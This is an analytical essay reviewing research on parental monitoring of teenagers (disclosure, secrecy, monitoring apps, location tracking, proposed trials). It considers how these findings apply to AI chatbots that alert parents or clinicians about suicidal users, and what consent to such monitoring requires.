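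All three studies measured whether teenagers *felt* their parents were intruding. A teenager with something to hide may find an ordinary question intrusive, while a teenager whose parents secretly read her messages may not notice. The research therefore supports a narrower claim than Hawk's: monitoring can leave parents knowing less when the child experiences it as an intrusion.

Secrecy could be a serious problem for the families with most reason to monitor. Biernesser, Montano and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression*, interviewed 23 young people in treatment for depression in Pittsburgh and 23 parents. Some parents kept their child's passwords or asked friends and siblings what the child was posting. The researchers warn that secrecy could do harm when a parent needs to step in over a child's low mood or suicidal thoughts.

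### What children think of parental control apps

In a 2018 paper, *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 unsolicited reviews of 37 parental control apps that children aged 8 to 19 had posted on Google's app store. Seventy-six per cent of the reviews gave the app one star. Children complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and had damaged their relationships with their parents.

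These reviews are good evidence of what children object to. They are less useful for estimating how many object, because a child who doesn't mind an app has less reason to review it than one who is angry about it. Many of the apps also blocked websites or limited screen time, so some of the anger was about losing access to the phone rather than about being watched.

A survey that put the question to everyone in its sample found much less discontent. Cottrell, Rishel and colleagues (2015), in *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?*, asked 519 teenagers in West Virginia whether, by the standard of a "good parent", their own parents should monitor them more, less or about the same. About the same was the answer of 73 per cent, while 16 per cent wanted less and 10 per cent wanted more. Even for telephone use, where discontent was highest, only 24 per cent wanted less. This sample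 has its own bias, since only 39 per cent of eligible families took part and each needed a willing parent. The survey also dates from 2009 to 2011 and asked about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show how the same teenagers would have felt about software that read their messages.

The teenagers who wanted *more* monitoring disclosed the least to their parents and took the most risks. A teenager's silence may mean that her parents pry too much, but it may also mean that nobody has been paying attention.

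### The hidden costs of control

None of these researchers could randomly assign parents to snoop, but economists have run experiments on a simpler version of the problem, in which one person can either trust another or force a minimum level of cooperation.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points. The agent could pass any number of them to a second player, the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum transfer. Agents passed on an average of about 23 points when left free and about 17.5 when the principal imposed a minimum of 10, although a purely selfish agent would have passed on nothing when free and exactly 10 under the minimum. Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

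The averages combine two kinds of agent. Control led those who would have given nothing to contribute more, and those who would have given generously to contribute less. Whether it increased contributions overall therefore depended on how many of each there were.

Later experiments suggest that control does less harm than the original experiment implied. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated it four times, with 476 participants, and published the results in 2012. They again found that control put some people off, but mostly not enough to outweigh what the principal gained by setting a minimum. In 2011, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic reported that people resented control less when it didn't single them out, or when it protected something that belonged to the principal. By analogy, a mother who turns on alerts for all her children when they get their first phones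 might cause less offence than one who turns them on for her son after a row.

The analogy is loose. The players were strangers exchanging small sums, and agents had to pay the minimum even if they resented it, whereas a teenager who resents a monitor can stop talking altogether.

### How much silence a monitor can afford

A monitor that discourages some teenagers from confiding may still do more good than harm if it gets help to more of those who keep talking. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off.

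Suppose that 100 teenagers are in danger. Without a monitor, 60 of them confide, either to a person or in writing, and half of those 60 get help, which makes 30. Now suppose a monitor gets help to 90 per cent of those who still confide. Fewer teenagers would be helped than before only if the number who confide fell below about 33, a drop of nearly half.

In general, let *c* be the number who confide without the monitor and *h* the share of them who get help, and let *c′* and *h′* be the same figures with it. The monitor helps more people whenever

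*c′* ÷ *c* > *h* ÷ *h′*

Here *h* ÷ *h′* is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so the monitor has to keep at least 56 per cent of the confidences.

The answer depends on how often confiding already led to help. If 80 per cent of the 60 who confided got help, 48 would be helped without a monitor, and a monitor would break even if it led about seven of the 60 to stop confiding. A monitor is therefore easier to justify where confiding seldom leads to help than in a family or school that already responds well.

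The example also assumes that the monitor picks up nothing about teenagers who don't confide. A monitor that detected signs of danger in their searches might get help to some of them. If it helped a fifth of those who don't confide, it would break even with only about 14 still confiding. But the example also ignores everyone who was never in danger, including those who suffer a false alarm.

Nobody knows how many teenagers keep quiet because a real monitor is watching them. Judging by the small effects in the family studies, a fall of nearly half would be surprising. But those studies measured everyday talk about friends and evenings out, and a teenager may be much less willing to disclose a suicidal thought or a pregnancy. What she expects her parents to do may matter as much as what they would do. *Late adolescents’ own and assumed parental preferences towards health-care related confidentiality*,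 a study of older teenagers in Belgium, makes this point about sexually transmitted infections. A teenager who believes her parents would disapprove may put off seeing a doctor, even if she is wrong.

The most doubtful assumption is that young people who stop confiding are in no more danger than those who continue. Suppose that 20 of the original 60 were in grave danger, and that exactly those 20 stopped confiding because of the monitor. The other 40 would still confide and 36 of them would get help, more than the 30 who would get help without the monitor. But none of the 20 in grave danger would get help, whereas about 10 of them would have without the monitor.

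## Whether parental monitoring reduces risky behaviour

This arithmetic rests on the assumption that a teenager becomes safer once an adult learns of a danger. Many parents assume the same. Most of the large body of research that seems to support them measured what parents know rather than what they do, such as asking questions and setting rules. Using software that reports on a phone, an account or a location is different from both, since a parent may know a great deal without it or very little despite having three tracking apps. There is much less evidence on whether such software protects teenagers.

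### What parents know

In 2021 the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the US government's national survey of high school students, included for the first time a question on how often parents or other adults in the family "know where you are going or with whom you will be". Dittus, Li and colleagues analysed the answers of about 9,000 pupils in *Parental Monitoring and Risk Behaviors and Experiences Among High School Students* (2023). Eighty-six per cent answered "always" or "most of the time", which the researchers classed as high monitoring.

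Highly monitored pupils did better on all nine outcomes in the analysis. The researchers divided the share of highly monitored pupils who reported each outcome by the share among the rest, adjusting for sex, race, sexual identity and school year. The ratio was 0.39 for attempting suicide in the past year, so attempts were 61 per cent less common among the highly monitored. It was also 0.39 for current marijuana use, 0.37 for misusing prescription opioids, 0.58 for online bullying and 0.70 for persistent sadness. The ratio for ever having had sex was 0.54, so this was 46 per cent less common, although the paper's text mistakenly gives 54 per cent.

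These are big differences, but teenagers who tell their parents where they are going also differ in other ways from those who don't. Dittus and colleagues suspect that the link with mental health reflects good relationships more than parental control, and they warn that a single survey can't establish cause. They did not adjust for family income or for how well parent and child got on.

The problem is especially clear for one of the nine outcomes, where highly monitored pupils were 60 per cent less likely to have *ever* been physically forced to have sex. A mother's knowledge of her daughter's plans this month cannot have prevented an assault two years ago. The mother may have known just as much then, but the assault may also have led the daughter to tell her less.

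Studies that follow teenagers over time can rule out some of these explanations. *Hopelessness as a Mediator* (Guerrero, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Pelham and colleagues, who found that less monitoring went with a greater chance of starting to use drugs or alcohol among young people who had at first denied using any. Existing drug use can't explain that result, though a new group of friends might explain both the drop in monitoring and the drug use. In their own study of 77 American teenagers whom the police had referred to the juvenile justice system, Guerrero and colleagues found no direct link between monitoring and the severity of either substance use or suicidal thinking. But the sample was small, and everyone in it had already used drugs or alcohol, so the study provides little evidence on whether monitoring stops people from starting.

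A stricter test is whether a teenager's behaviour changes when their parents' knowledge changes. Alexander, Freis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use*, followed 670 twins from Colorado, aged 14 to 17 at the start, for up to two years. An app on each twin's phone asked about alcohol and cannabis roughly once a week, and every two months it asked how much their parents knew about their friends, money, free time and evenings. The researchers then fitted a separate curve for each twin, of this form:

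level = *a* + *b* × years since 14 + *c* × (years since 14)² + error

Here *a* is the twin's level at 14, *b* is how fast that level was changing and *c* is how much the change sped up or slowed down. Each twin had one curve for parental knowledge and others for alcohol and cannabis.

At the start of the study, twins whose parents knew more drank less (a correlation of −0.29) and used less cannabis (−0.24), which matches the usual finding. But drinking and cannabis use did not rise significantly faster where parents' knowledge fell faster. The correlations between the rates of change were −0.12 for alcohol and −0.14 for cannabis, with margins of error from nearly −0.3 to just above zero. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong effect at this age, but it does not rule out a modest one.

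Studying twins also let the researchers look for genetic influences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so a trait on which identical twins are more alike is probably partly genetic. Parental knowledge was substantially heritable. This could be because a teenager's temperament affects how much their parents find out. However, the researchers found no evidence that the same genes explained the link between parental knowledge and substance use.

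The phones also recorded where the twins were. Twins who increasingly spent their nights away from home also tended to increase their cannabis use (changes in time at home and in cannabis use correlated at −0.53). Yet twins who were often out late reported about as much parental knowledge as those who stayed in, so location data may contain information that parents lack. No parent saw the data, so the study can't show whether seeing it would have helped.

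Parents' knowledge may matter more for younger teenagers. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* (Olsson, Kalin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that has followed 1,885 pupils from four municipalities in southern Sweden since they were 12 or 13. In early and middle adolescence, a rise in parents' knowledge tended to precede a fall in drunkenness. In late adolescence the order reversed, and parents knew less the year after a teenager started getting drunk more often. The review gives no effect sizes, but the pattern fits the weak results for the twins, whose average age was already 16 when they joined their study.

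### Rules and questions

Much of what parents know depends on what their children tell them, so parents can't simply decide to know more. They can ask more questions or set firmer rules, and these seem to have different effects.

The best evidence comes from annual surveys of 4,937 pupils in Northern Ireland between the ages of about 11 and 16, reported in *Assessing elements of a family approach to reduce adolescent drinking frequency* (McCann, Perra and colleagues, 2016). The surveys separately measured parents' control (such as requiring permission to go out), parents' questions, pupils' disclosure and pupils' secrecy. Pupils under more control in one year drank less often the next. In the final year, each standard deviation of extra control multiplied the odds of drinking more often by 0.86. If 30 per cent of pupils would otherwise drink every week, that would reduce the figure to about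 27 per cent. Keeping fewer secrets had a similar association (odds ratio 0.83), while parents' questions made no difference (odds ratio 1.01).

Drinking also affected the parents. Weekly drinkers reported less parental control the following year than pupils who didn't drink, by 0.15 standard deviations, and more secrecy, by 0.42. McCann and colleagues suggest that parents who learn of the drinking may take it as a sign of maturity or give up trying to prevent it, or that the teenagers may push harder for freedom. In a one-off survey, any of these would make lax rules look more harmful than they are.

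Because this study took earlier drinking into account, its result for control is harder to dismiss than the American survey's. But it did not separate lasting differences between families from changes within them, and doing so reversed the result in one of the Dutch studies of secrecy. The pupils also supplied all the information, and a boy who drinks may describe his parents as less strict than they would describe themselves.

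In the Swedish research, Olsson and colleagues likewise report that rules helped to prevent criminal behaviour, while asking questions had no similar protective effect. Asking could make things worse, especially for adventurous teenagers and those who got on badly with their parents. This is compatible with the evidence that questions prompt a little more disclosure, because a teenager might tell a parent about a party and still get drunk there. It is also possible that parents ask more questions when they already see trouble coming.

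Randomised trials could settle whether parental monitoring reduces risky behaviour, and researchers have run many trials of programmes that train parents. Alexander and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that such programmes reduce teenage substance use by a small to moderate amount. This is the strongest evidence that parents can influence what teenagers do by changing their own behaviour. But the programmes usually teach parents to be warmer and less harsh as well as to supervise more closely, so nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from the supervision. Alexander and colleagues call for trials that test each component separately.

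Metzger, Ice and Cottrell (2012), in *But I Trust My Teen*, describe a trial that assigned 339 pairs of parents and teenagers to a monitoring programme and 169 to a control group, and followed them for a year. They analysed whether parents' beliefs about trust, privacy and teenage experimentation predicted changes in monitoring and open communication, but not whether the teenagers became safer.

### Monitoring software

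*A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues) surveyed 215 pairs of American parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Just over half of the parents at least occasionally used software to monitor their teenager's messages or choice of apps. The teenagers rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how often in the past year they had experienced harassment, sexual approaches, misuse of their personal information or exposure to explicit material online. The odds that a parent used monitoring software doubled with each extra point on this scale.

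Controlling parents were also more likely to use monitoring software. The odds of using it fell by a factor of about three for each extra point on a five-point scale of how much independence parents said they gave. Teenagers whose parents gave them little independence also reported more online victimisation and more trouble with their peers.

Monitoring software, strictness and refusing to let a child make decisions are different forms of control, and only some of them were associated with more risk in the survey. Teenagers whose parents were stricter, in the sense of supervising more closely, reported less victimisation. The worst-off teenagers had parents who neither supervised them much nor supported their independence.

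Ghosh and colleagues raise the possibility that monitoring apps do more harm than good, but they think it more likely that victimisation leads parents to monitor. That is the natural explanation, but parents' own estimates of how often their children had been victimised did not predict whether they used software. Parents may have reacted to a child's low mood without knowing the cause. With only 215 parent-teenager pairs, the difference between their reports could also be partly due to chance.

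A larger and more recent survey covered milder kinds of software. For *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) surveyed 525 Dutch parent-teenager pairs in October 2024. The teenagers were 11 to 18 years old and 14 on average. Nearly every parent (99.6 per cent) did some tracking. Ninety-six per cent checked grades, homework or attendance through a school portal, 90 per cent looked at the teenager's bank account and 66 per cent tracked the teenager's location. Twenty-nine per cent checked the location several times a week or more.

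Most of the teenagers accepted parental tracking. About a quarter said it was "not okay" for parents to track their location, but fewer than one in a hundred rejected all three kinds of tracking, and 28 per cent found all three entirely acceptable. Teenagers in 2024 were more accepting of location and financial tracking than those in a separate sample of 175 pairs from 2019. Parents also tracked location more often in 2024 than in 2019, so the teenagers may have got used to it.

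Frequent tracking had no robust link with teenagers' anxiety, depressive symptoms or frustrated autonomy (the sense that they do most things because they have to). The only apparent link with well-being was slightly lower anxiety among teenagers whose parents checked their bank accounts more often, and it disappeared after adjustment for age, sex and education.

The result for autonomy counts against the strongest causal version of the self-defeat argument. If everyday tracking badly damaged teenagers' sense of running their own lives, the most heavily tracked teenagers should have reported feeling less in control. But the teenagers were surveyed only once, and the survey measured how autonomous they felt, which may differ from how capable they are of directing themselves. It also covered the tracking of grades, location and bank balances. As Boele and colleagues acknowledge, teenagers may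 regard what they do on their phones as more private than any of these.

American research on location tracking found much the same. Boele and colleagues cite a study by Burnell and colleagues in which 51 per cent of 646 parents tracked their teenager's location. The study found that how often parents did so was unrelated to emotional or behavioural problems. Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships*, apparently describing the same research, reports that a further 14 per cent of parents said they used a tracking app but their child said they weren't being tracked. A teenager who doesn't know about an app has no reason to behave differently because of it, so studies that count such families as tracked will tend to underestimate the effect of feeling watched.

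### Why the correlations mislead

The families who monitor their children most already differed from other families before they started. Some have a child who has already been in trouble or a parent who expects trouble. An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences can distort a comparison with families who monitor less.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers were harassed online last year. Half of their parents then install a monitoring app, as do a fifth of the other parents. The app is now used on 230 teenagers, 50 of whom were harassed last year, and 770 are without it, including the other 50 who were harassed. Suppose also that without the app, 60 per cent of those already harassed and 5 per cent of the others would be harassed this year, and that the app prevents a third of these cases among the teenagers who have it.

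Among the 230 teenagers with the app, 39 would have been harassed this year without it, and the app reduces that to 26, or 11.3 per cent. Among the 770 without the app, 66 are harassed, or 8.6 per cent. A survey would find a higher rate of harassment among the teenagers with the app, even though the app prevented a third of the cases that would have occurred in that group.

In general, the difference that a survey finds is the sum of two parts:

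difference between the groups = effect of the app + difference there would have been anyway

In the example, the app lowers the harassment rate by 5.7 percentage points, but without it the monitored group's rate would have been 8.4 points higher than the unmonitored group's. The survey would therefore show a rate 2.7 points higher in the monitored group, as if the app increased harassment. Asking about harassment before the app was installed would help a great deal, but it would help less if parents were reacting to something the researchers hadn't measured, such as a new boyfriend.

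Selection can also make monitoring look better than it is. If parents relax their rules once a teenager is drinking, as they seem to in Northern Ireland, the parents who stay strict will be those whose teenagers drink least. A girl who gets on well with her mother may both tell her more and drink less, even if what her mother knows has no effect. Selection probably helps explain why studies of parental knowledge tend to look encouraging while the main study of message-monitoring software looks alarming.

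In the Dutch study, parents who tracked their children more were somewhat more overprotective. This held for school, money and location when parents rated themselves, but only for school and money when their children rated them. Parents who tracked more were also less tolerant of uncertainty and more likely to see the world as dangerous. These links were all weak, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2, and general anxiety did not predict tracking in the main sample. Parents who frequently checked school portals also described themselves as more emotionally supportive, so frequent tracking is a poor guide to what a family is like.

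Even so, a father who thinks the world is dangerous may track his son's phone and also stop him from going out. If the son is lonely or stays out of trouble, the tracking may not be the cause.

Parents' knowledge is a good sign that a teenager is doing well, but it is partly a result of the teenager doing well. Sensible rules probably reduce drinking and delinquency a little, but asking questions alone does not seem to reduce either. The research doesn't show that monitoring apps protect teenagers or that they generally harm them. The Dutch and American results make it unlikely that ordinary location tracking causes large and widespread harm to teenagers' mental health.

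### A trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would recruit families who don't yet use monitoring software and assign them at random to four groups. One would get free software, one coaching on rules and conversation, one both, and one neither. Random assignment would spread worried parents and troubled teenagers evenly across the groups, and researchers could measure the software's effect with and without coaching.

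Some parents would ignore the software and some in the other groups would buy their own. *Monitoring by Parents and Hypothesized Male-Female Differences* notes that researchers can encourage parents in such trials but can't compel them. The trial should therefore compare everyone offered the software with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Dropping the families who ignored it would bring the selection problem back. If the offer affects teenagers only by getting more parents to use the software, researchers can then estimate its effect on the families that the offer persuaded:

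effect of using the software = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

For example, suppose 70 per cent of families offered the software used it, compared with 20 per cent of families not offered it, and the rate of harassment was two percentage points lower among all the families offered it. Using the software would then have lowered the rate by about four points in the families who used it because of the offer.

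The trial couldn't rely on alerts or parents' reports to count incidents, because the software would reveal more incidents and so appear to cause them. Hospital records and confidential surveys of the teenagers would be fairer measures. The surveys should also cover what teenagers tell their parents and how much they decide for themselves. Repeating those questions a year after the software was switched off would test whether monitoring had reduced the teenagers' capacity for autonomy or only how much they used it while monitored. Researchers would have to act if a teenager reported being in immediate danger, and to say so in advance, so even the group without the software would have some protective monitoring.

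The number of families needed depends on how rare the outcome is. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in a yearly rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual standard of statistical significance, each side of the comparison needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A trial would need about 1,400 families in each group to detect a fall in harassment from 20 to 16 per cent. Detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 10 to 8 per cent would take about 3,200 in each group, which is expensive but possible. If one teenager in 10,000 died by suicide each year and software halved that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 in each group to detect the change within a year. Only a company or government that introduced alerts to large numbers of families in a random order could find out whether the alerts prevent deaths.

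## What carries over from parents to AI monitors

Until someone runs a trial of that size, the research on parents is the largest body of evidence about protective monitoring, and it is tempting to apply it to chatbots. Doing so means arguing by analogy:

1. When teenagers feel that their parents are intruding, some of them say less, and the parents may end up knowing less.
2. An AI monitor resembles an intrusive parent in the respects that produce this effect.
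3. So people who know about an AI monitor will say less to it, and it may miss the dangers it exists to find.

The family studies disagree about how often premise 1 is true. Even if it is always true, the conclusion also depends on premise 2. If teenagers tell their parents less because they notice the monitoring, dislike what may follow and are able to withhold information, then an AI monitor will have the same effect on users when those three conditions hold. Other differences between parents and AI monitors, such as whether the watcher loves the person being watched, matter only if they change one of these conditions.

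### Between conversation and tracking

Boele and colleagues contrast how parents learn things through conversation with how they learn them through digital tracking. The right-hand column of this table applies the same eight headings to an AI system that reads conversations.

| | Conversation with parents | Digital tracking | AI that reads conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | What parent and child tell each other | Location apps, school portals, banking apps | What the user writes to the chatbot |
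| Accuracy | Subjective, perhaps incomplete | Objective and precise | Exact record of the words, fallible reading of their meaning |
| Context | Rich in feelings and motives | No feelings or motives | Rich, though the recipient may get only a category of concern |
| Timeliness | Before or after the event | Instant, with a history | Fast detection, slower if a person reviews it |
| Watcher's effort | Active asking | Very little | Very little until an alert |
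| Young person's agency | Can tell, lie or withhold | Little or none | Can withhold, reword or go elsewhere |
| Consent | Implied by taking part | Not always necessary | Varies from an accepted invitation to none |
| Awareness | Usually aware | Often unaware of when or how | Perhaps a notice, easily forgotten |

An AI monitor can read what a user says in conversation, and it is as convenient as a location tracker. A location app can show that a girl is at a railway station at midnight, but not why. Her chats might explain it, but only if she chooses to write about it, and leaving something out of a chat is easier than leaving her phone at home. The studies that found little harm from location tracking are therefore a poor guide to chat monitoring. Research on what teenagers tell their parents is a better guide.

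### How a company differs from a parent

A mother who reads her daughter's diary still has to see her every day, and the two can argue, apologise and agree on new rules. A company can't do any of this with the users it monitors. A teenager may also take a parent's question as a sign of care, but an automated check gives users less reason to think anyone cares.

Being read by a stranger can feel easier than being read by someone you know. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who share chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. Some interviewees preferred sharing with strangers because they felt more self-conscious when friends or relatives might read their chats. A company's reviewer is also a stranger, so users like these may worry less about the reviewer than about the parent or partner who gets the alert.

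Many users are adults who can switch to another chatbot, and nobody has a parent's authority over them. For these users, experiments on surveillance by companies and governments are more relevant than studies of families. Their fears also differ. Nine of the women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried about government access to their conversations about reproductive health. A participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people.

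Parents also adjust to their own child. A father who knows that his son writes horror stories will ignore a sentence in a story that would alarm him in a letter. A company generally applies one threshold to everyone. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people in every million, so a badly chosen threshold does far more harm than one father who worries too much.

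Children usually learn what upsets their parents, but users have to guess what a company will flag. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report a conversation to the police. People who don't know the threshold may avoid harmless topics too. One woman in the reproductive-health study suspected that certain prompts were "red flags".

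Companies' records can also outlast a parent's memory. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, notes that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations. Reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for seven, so a score from a boy's bad night at 15 could remain until he is 22.

A counsellor may be a better comparison than a parent. As Cheon and colleagues point out, people tell both counsellors and chatbots dangerous thoughts, and counsellors may break a confidence to prevent serious harm. Otherwise, counsellors have a professional duty of confidentiality that AI companies do not have. A user who treats a chatbot like a counsellor may therefore expect more privacy than she has.

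### When the confidant is also the watcher

A girl whose mother snoops can stop confiding in her and still confide in a friend. But to hide something from a chatbot's monitor, she has to hide it from the chatbot too, so she loses whatever help the chatbot was giving her.

Teenagers with the fewest alternatives to chatbots may have the most to lose. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *I am here for you* (2025) suggests that adolescents with weaker relationships and more distress may be especially drawn to chatbots, though the study couldn't establish whether the distress came before the preference.

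Chatbots also collect a different kind of information than Dutch parents' trackers do. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed users' chat histories and found that, where people disclosed a lot about themselves, 61 per cent of conversations involved emotional distress, 18 per cent suicidal thoughts and 17.5 per cent substance use. Unlike a banking app, a chatbot has a manner that encourages people to confide in it. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy.

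Some people turn to a chatbot to keep their troubles from those around them. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Sixty-two per cent said they did so because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, while 40 per cent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. An alert to a mother or husband could therefore reach the person the user was trying to spare. A fifth of the sample feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would look after him if the respondent was admitted to hospital.

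### Whether a machine feels less judgmental

One could reply that people mind being monitored by a machine less than by a parent. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher quoted in UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, says that people confide in chatbots because they believe a non-human won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them.

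In the best-known experiment on this, from 2014, researchers at the University of Southern California asked 239 people to talk to Ellie, a virtual interviewer. They told one group that Ellie was fully automated and the other that a person in another room was observing and guiding the interview (New Statesman, 2014). Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things and showed their sadness more intensely (Health Exec, *Patients share more with virtual docs*).

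This supports the reply only when people believe that no human is involved. Ellie asked the questions in both groups, and believing that a human was involved made people less open. A chatbot with human reviewers and alerts is closer to the condition in which people held back, because it can tell the school what a pupil said, even though it won't tease the pupil.

But a human presence doesn't always discourage people from disclosing things. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which participants told more to a chatbot presented as a person, and found it more comforting, even though most suspected it was software. How much people disclose probably depends more on what they expect the human to do than on whether one is present.

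If people do find machines easier to talk to, that is also an argument for monitoring those conversations. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* warns that people may tell an AI system about their distress while still hiding it elsewhere. A monitor might then identify a distressed boy who would not have told a parent even if asked, but it can involve a parent only by revealing something he had chosen not to tell them.

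### Whether people tell a monitored chatbot less

There is little direct evidence on this. A good test would randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without alerts, make sure they understood which they had, and compare what they disclosed. The closest studies involve other technologies or lack a comparison group.

The most worrying result comes from phone surveys. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked adults with recent suicidal thoughts to report their thoughts three times a day for 30 days. If someone rated active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone within 12 hours. Afterwards, 81 participants recalled having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 59 per cent said they had understated or hidden them at least once, and 32 per cent repeatedly.

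Among those who had considered hiding or understating their thoughts, the most common reason was not wanting the call. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation. Yet the researchers had explained the procedure in detail beforehand, and no check-in led to a police visit or a hospital stay.

Every participant faced the possibility of a call, so the study can't show how many would have hidden their thoughts anyway. The prospect of a call didn't stop all disclosure, because 92 of the 94 participants in the follow-up had reported some suicidal thinking. But someone can stay below a threshold by reporting a 2 instead of a 3. When the researchers asked what would have made reporting more comfortable, 23 of the 43 people who gave usable answers wanted certain safety procedures dropped or made optional. Three said that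 knowing someone would check in had helped.

A study of an actual chatbot is more encouraging. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested Sona, a mental health chatbot that warned users its clinical team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. Of 624 adults in the first phase, 13 per cent still reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, within the 9 to 15 per cent range found in outpatient mental health care. The second phase also scanned conversations, which produced 50 alerts among 650 people in a month. Clinicians failed to reach 99 of the people who triggered alerts in that phase, but 55 of them kept talking to Sona.

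So the warning didn't stop everyone from disclosing or drive everyone away, but some participants may not have believed it. Several of the seven who gave interviews were surprised that a person had contacted them, including some who remembered the notice. One said, "I didn't think you guys would actually do it." People who don't believe a warning have no reason to hold back, and they may become more careful after the first call. Sona also had no unmonitored comparison group, and the research team included staff from a digital therapeutics company.

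Glasner and colleagues also found signs that what people tell software may differ from what they tell a person. In the first phase, 22 people who had reported such thoughts on screen agreed to answer a clinician's screening questions, and 15 said no to all four. The two sets of questions differ, so this doesn't prove that anyone concealed anything, but some people may have found it harder to repeat a disclosure to a caller.

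Song and colleagues found that people change their behavior when they expect someone to read their chats, although the readers in their study were other people on the same account. Users wrote more formally, left out personal matters, deleted conversations or opened separate free accounts. Their concern was reasonable, since 30 of the 36 people interviewed admitted looking at someone else's chats. The separate accounts matter most for a protective monitor, because a teenager who opens one will look fine on the account her parents have linked.

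Varadarajan and colleagues asked people how a chatbot should respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Participants ranked six responses, three that continued the conversation and three that offered crisis resources or a human. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the resource-or-human responses from the average rank of the other three, so a positive score meant a preference for outside help. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored 1.30, those with some scored 0.54, and those with at least two signs of serious risk scored 0.07. These are preferences about a hypothetical message, and a score near zero means indifference rather than opposition. Still, they weaken the assumption that the people who stop confiding because of a monitor will be those in least danger.

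There is little evidence on teenagers themselves. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, and most wanted real-time alerts about worrying chats. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), an expert predicted that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. ChatGPT's alerts reveal much less than such a log would, and an adult's prediction is weak evidence of what a fifteen-year-old would do.

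### Which findings transfer

AI monitoring has the same selection problem as parental monitoring, because parents who link their teenager's ChatGPT account will differ from parents who don't. Disclosure also matters for AI monitoring, since a chat monitor has only what the user types, while a parent can also ring another parent. People probably hold back from an AI monitor, as they do from a parent, when they expect an unwelcome response, and the phone surveys support this.

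Teenagers increasingly accept location tracking, and chat alerts could become ordinary in the same way, but a conversation about self-harm is more personal than a location. The small benefit of parents asking questions may also carry over to AI monitors. Sona's designers instructed it to ask directly about safety when several indirect warning signs appeared together, and one user whom a clinician had contacted was pleased that people were concerned.

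The effect sizes don't transfer, because they describe everyday talk between people who go on living together. The evidence that parents' rules reduce drinking doesn't transfer either, because an alert isn't a rule and nobody has a parent's authority to set one for an adult. We also learn little about trust in companies from the Chinese pupils who trusted the parents monitoring them, because those pupils had known their parents all their lives. An adult who turns on a monitor has no such history with the company behind it, so much more depends on what she has agreed to.

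## Consent to being monitored

Consent changes what other people may do to someone. Surgery, for example, may be an assault if the patient hasn't agreed to it. Valid consent to a protective monitor would likewise answer most of the complaint that the monitor infringes the user's right to decide, even if being monitored still makes her write more guardedly.

### What valid consent requires

The usual conditions for consent come from medical ethics. A person must have and understand the relevant information, agree voluntarily, be competent to decide, and be able to withdraw later.

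The information relevant to consent includes what the monitor reads, what kinds of writing set off an alert, who receives the alert and what the recipient may do. Companies have a reason to keep the exact trigger secret, since users who know it can avoid setting it off. Consent can still be valid without that detail. Patients agree to operations without knowing where each stitch will go, and a user could agree to alerts about serious signs of suicidal intent without seeing the scoring rule. But she does need to know that company staff may read her messages before an alert goes out.

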